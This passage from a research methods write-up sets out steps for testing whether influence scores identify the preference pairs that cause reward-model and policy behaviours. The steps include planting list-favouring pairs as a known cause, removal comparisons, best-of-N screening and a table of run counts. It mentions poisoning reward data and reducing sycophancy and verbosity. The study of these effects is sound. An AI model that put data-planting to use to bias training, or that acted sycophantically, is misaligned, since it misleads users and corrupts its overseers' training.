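2. **Check for redundancy.** Fit reward models to random samples of different sizes and measure the average reward gap between responses with and without the behaviour. If the gap has stopped growing well before the full dataset, run the test on a smaller sample, where each pair still matters.
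3. **Plant a known cause.** In *From Lists to Emojis*, adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of a dataset of 71,600, raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A method that cannot find about 500 such pairs is unlikely to find a subtler cause.
4. **Choose the comparison groups.** Remove the top-scoring pairs in one version of the data, and the same number of random pairs in another, matched for length, type of prompt and the model that wrote the responses. In a third version, remove pairs chosen by a simple rule, such as gradient size or a language-model judge's rating. Use a different random group in each run, so that the result does not depend on one lucky draw.
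5. **Refit the reward model and test it cheaply.** Score stored responses from the original policy and measure the reward gap. Then let each reward model choose the best of several responses. In *BiasReducer* (2026), edits to a reward model that reduced verbosity and sycophancy in best-of-N selection also reduced them after GRPO, so this is a reasonable screen, though it can miss effects that build up during training.
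6. **Train the policies.** Start each run from the same reference policy, with the same prompts and β, and give each its own refitted reward model. Measure a few unrelated abilities as well, to catch runs that simply failed.

If developers also fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred responses, measuring the total effect of the preference pairs requires removing them from both fine-tuning and reward model training. Relabelling belongs in a separate experiment because it measures how well a correction works rather than the effect of the original labels.

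The number of runs depends on the standard deviation between identical runs, s, and the effect one wants to detect, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the data needs about 16·(s/d)² + 1 policies:

| Standard deviation between runs | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 20 points | Effect of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 17 | 5 | 3 |
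| 30 points | 145 | 37 | 17 |

The lower row matches the spread that Nautiyal saw. An experiment with only the 72 runs calculated earlier would miss an effect of 10 points about half the time. A pilot of five runs on the full data gives only a rough first estimate of s, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Using the same seeds for every version may reduce the noise. In Nautiyal's retraining test, removing random rollouts didn't change any seed's result, although one of the three runs was already at 100% and could not have risen.

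The main test uses four versions of the data: the full set and one version for each of the three removals. The planted test uses three: one with all the pairs, one with the top-ranked pairs removed, and one with random pairs removed. If the effect is twice the standard deviation, five runs of each version are enough, for a total of 35 policies. If the effect only equals the standard deviation, the main test needs 17 runs of each version, which raises the total to about 83, assuming five are still enough for the planted test. Every policy also needs its own reward model, though refitting one takes less compute than training a policy. Developers can reuse the runs on the full data to test other claims.

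If removing the top-scoring pairs reduces the behaviour more than random removal but no more than removal by the simple rule, the pairs matter but the influence calculation was unnecessary. If the reward gap shrinks but the policy's behaviour stays the same, the scores were right about the reward model, and the cause may lie in the reference policy or in how the policy responds to rewards. If neither the reward gap nor the behaviour changes, the result is harder to interpret. Adding the top-scoring pairs to a dataset that does not produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal, can show whether those pairs can cause it, even if other pairs make them redundant in the original dataset.
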